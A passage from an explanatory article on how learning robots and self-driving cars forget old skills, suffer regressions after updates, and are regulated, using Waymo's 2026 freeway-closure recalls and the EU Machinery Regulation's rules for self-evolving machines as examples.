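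These studies are good evidence that combining methods works better than imitation alone. However, the robots mostly practiced the same tasks they were tested on. A robot that has folded a thousand shirts has had many chances to fix its mistakes with shirts, but it may have learned little about handling an unfamiliar problem, such as a collapsing table.

### How a new lesson can erase an old one

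A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters. If engineers retrain a delivery robot only on recordings of dark traffic lights, the adjustments that make it better at those lights may also change what it does at working ones. The engineers couldn't detect any damage from the new recordings, because none of them show working lights. This is the catastrophic forgetting that affected the Pong agent.

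The simplest protection is to mix old examples into the new data, though a company may have too many recordings to retrain on all of them. Another is to restrict how far important parameters can move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues proposed this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017). Their method minimizes

*L*(new data) + (λ/2) Σ *Fᵢ*(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*,old)²

Here *L* is the error on the new data, θ*ᵢ* is one of the network's parameters and *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on it. Moving an important parameter away from its old value raises the total sharply, while an unimportant one can change freely. If the constant λ is too high, the robot can't learn about dark lights, and if it is too low, the robot forgets what it learned about working ones.

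Trial and error may also cause less forgetting than imitation does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on language models and a robot policy. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning strengthens actions the model already sometimes takes, so it tends to find a solution close to its old behavior. Demonstrations can pull the model toward behavior very different from its own. With Recap, Physical Intelligence took a different precaution, starting each round of training from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's result so that unwanted changes wouldn't build up.

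Forgetting is one cause of a *regression*, an update that makes something worse that used to work. Regressions can be hard to find because the same update may improve the behavior engineers were trying to fix. Suppose a new version of a car's software reduces the error rate at road closures from 20 to 2 percent, and one trip in 10,000 meets a closure. Over a million trips, that prevents 18 errors. If the update also raises errors at ordinary intersections from one to two per million intersections, and each trip passes 50 of them, it causes 50 additional errors. A test at 100,000 ordinary intersections would probably show no errors from either version.

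Waymo's school bus recall may be a real-world example of a regression. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on before it had retracted its stop arm or turned off its lights. The recall covers software starting with the August 20, 2025 release, which suggests but doesn't prove that an update introduced the fault.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

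Waymo's trouble with freeway construction in 2026 is an unusually well-documented test of whether a lesson lasts. The company has a large fleet, detailed recordings and a team of engineers, and it had to report its fixes to the government.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first incidents were in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

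Waymo found that its software had failed to recognize the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The software update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more if a car got into a zone. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every driverless vehicle had the update.

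Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. Rivers reports that the company's next recall filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. According to the filing, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated the software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

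| Incidents in 2026 | What Waymo changed afterwards |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19: six entries past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Temporary freeway restrictions, better awareness of closures |
| May 18: seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Freeway pause, then an update to recognition, priorities and speed |
| October 1 to November 6: eight closed-lane incidents | An update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
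| November 9: three cars entered coned-off lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |

Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, while the filing lists three entries on November 9. These could be separate events or the same event with two dates. The date matters because only an entry after the November 6 update would show that the update had failed to prevent one.

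On November 6, another Waymo tried to pass a police *traffic break* on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it, for example while workers clear debris ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan admits to being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police, as most drivers would.

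California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations on November 11. A department spokesperson told KQED that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the earlier restrictions and fixes (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order covers Waymo's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, and remains in force until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continues to test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

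On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no final fix as of November 30. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Waymo filed that recall after a collision in which one of its cars followed the directions of an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on November 6.

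Waymo replied that recalls are "standard steps" in how it tests and improves its technology, and that none of the closed-lane events led to a collision or an injury. It described the freeway episodes as largely isolated. In addition to the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, the company reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. As with the school buses, neither figure includes incidents in which a car endangers people without hitting anyone.

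### Why the fixes didn't cover the next case

Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in 38 days in the spring and 11 times in 40 days in the fall. These counts don't show that the June update achieved nothing, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of closures that the cars handled correctly is unknown. The update may have cut entries per closure by more than half and still left enough for regulators to act.

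Each fix seems to have been narrower than the problem. After Phoenix, Waymo worked on closures that its cars could have known about in advance. The Bay Area cars then misjudged cones and the relative danger of other hazards. The June update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break involves police cars but often no cones, so that improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

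A large fleet also provides less variety than its size suggests. The seven cars in May all ran similar software, so one weakness could affect them all, and the engineers may have received several recordings of much the same scene. A policy trained on those recordings could learn to avoid that arrangement of cones without learning what a closed lane is, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right without learning what a coin was.

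Hogan argues that a robotaxi will have to meet such cases one at a time, and that Waymo will solve them recall by recall. The officer who disappears from view is a good example, since nobody can list every way that could happen. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the same pattern as the company expands to more cities. But engineers can rebuild an incident in simulation and change it, rather than wait for each variant to occur on the road. Five kinds of marking, four lane layouts, three lighting conditions and four levels of traffic give 240 versions of a single closure.

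Engineers should keep some of those versions out of training and use them only for testing. If the car handles the closures it practiced on but enters the others, it has memorized the incident. Even a perfect result covers only the variations someone thought to include. All 240 closures in this example have markings, so none resembles a traffic break. Real driving can then confirm the fix, though slowly. By the rule of three, a company's cars must encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95 percent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

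### Why machines rarely retrain themselves at work

After a Waymo drives into a construction zone, engineers study the recording, train or program a new version of the driving policy, and install it across the fleet. The car doesn't update its own policy. Delivery robots and factory arms generally work the same way, even though some of the methods described earlier could update a policy within minutes.

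One reason is that evidence of safety applies only to the version that was tested. If each of the 4,488 cars learned separately, each would soon have its own policy. Two million miles a week, spread evenly, would give each car about 450 miles. At that rate, one car would need about 129 years to drive the three million miles needed to show that it crashes less than once per million miles, and its policy would have changed long before then.

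A single experience is also weak evidence. A car that gets through a closed lane without a collision might label the lane usable, even though workers were standing beside it. A person reviewing the video would see the workers and could correct the label before any car learns from it. And if people could teach a robot directly on the street, some would deliberately teach it badly for fun.

Engineers can test a central update in stages. They run it on recordings of past incidents and on simulated variants, and then in *shadow mode*, where the new policy computes actions on a working vehicle while the old policy controls it. Shadow mode safely reveals where the two policies disagree, but it can't show what would have happened if the new policy had been driving. Engineers can then deploy the update to a small part of the fleet and restore the old version if something gets worse.

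Machines adapt on the spot in more limited ways. Woowa Brothers' robots share the locations of construction work on a map, and the four-legged A1 adjusted its gait to slippery ground without changing any of its network parameters. When a road has just closed, a shared map entry can reach the next car within minutes, long before a retrained policy is ready. The entry helps only at that location, so the fleet also needs the retrained policy.

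### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets rules for products whose behavior can change through machine learning. It applies from January 20, 2027, officially corrected from January 14 in the original text. It covers industrial robots and probably most sidewalk delivery robots, but not type-approved cars, which have their own legislation.

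Its strictest procedure applies to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a *safety function*, such as a learned detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The manufacturer can't certify such a system alone, so an independent organization, called a notified body, has to assess it. A policy that only chooses how to grip a parcel doesn't fall under this procedure if a separate system keeps people safe.

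The regulation also sets requirements for the design of control systems that evolve:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
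- Safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Records of new versions of that software must remain available for five years.

Before selling the machine, a manufacturer also has to consider the hazards that its intended evolution could create. These rules still allow learning at work. A robot arm could keep improving its grip every day inside a fixed speed limit and a fixed work area, as long as the system that stops the arm to protect people stays within its approved limits. It would be much harder to get approval for an arm that gradually learned how close it could come to a person.

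The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's not entirely clear whether the term covers a network that a company trains in advance and then freezes. A change to a machine after its sale, such as an update, can count as a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs new protective measures. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part, including a new safety assessment.
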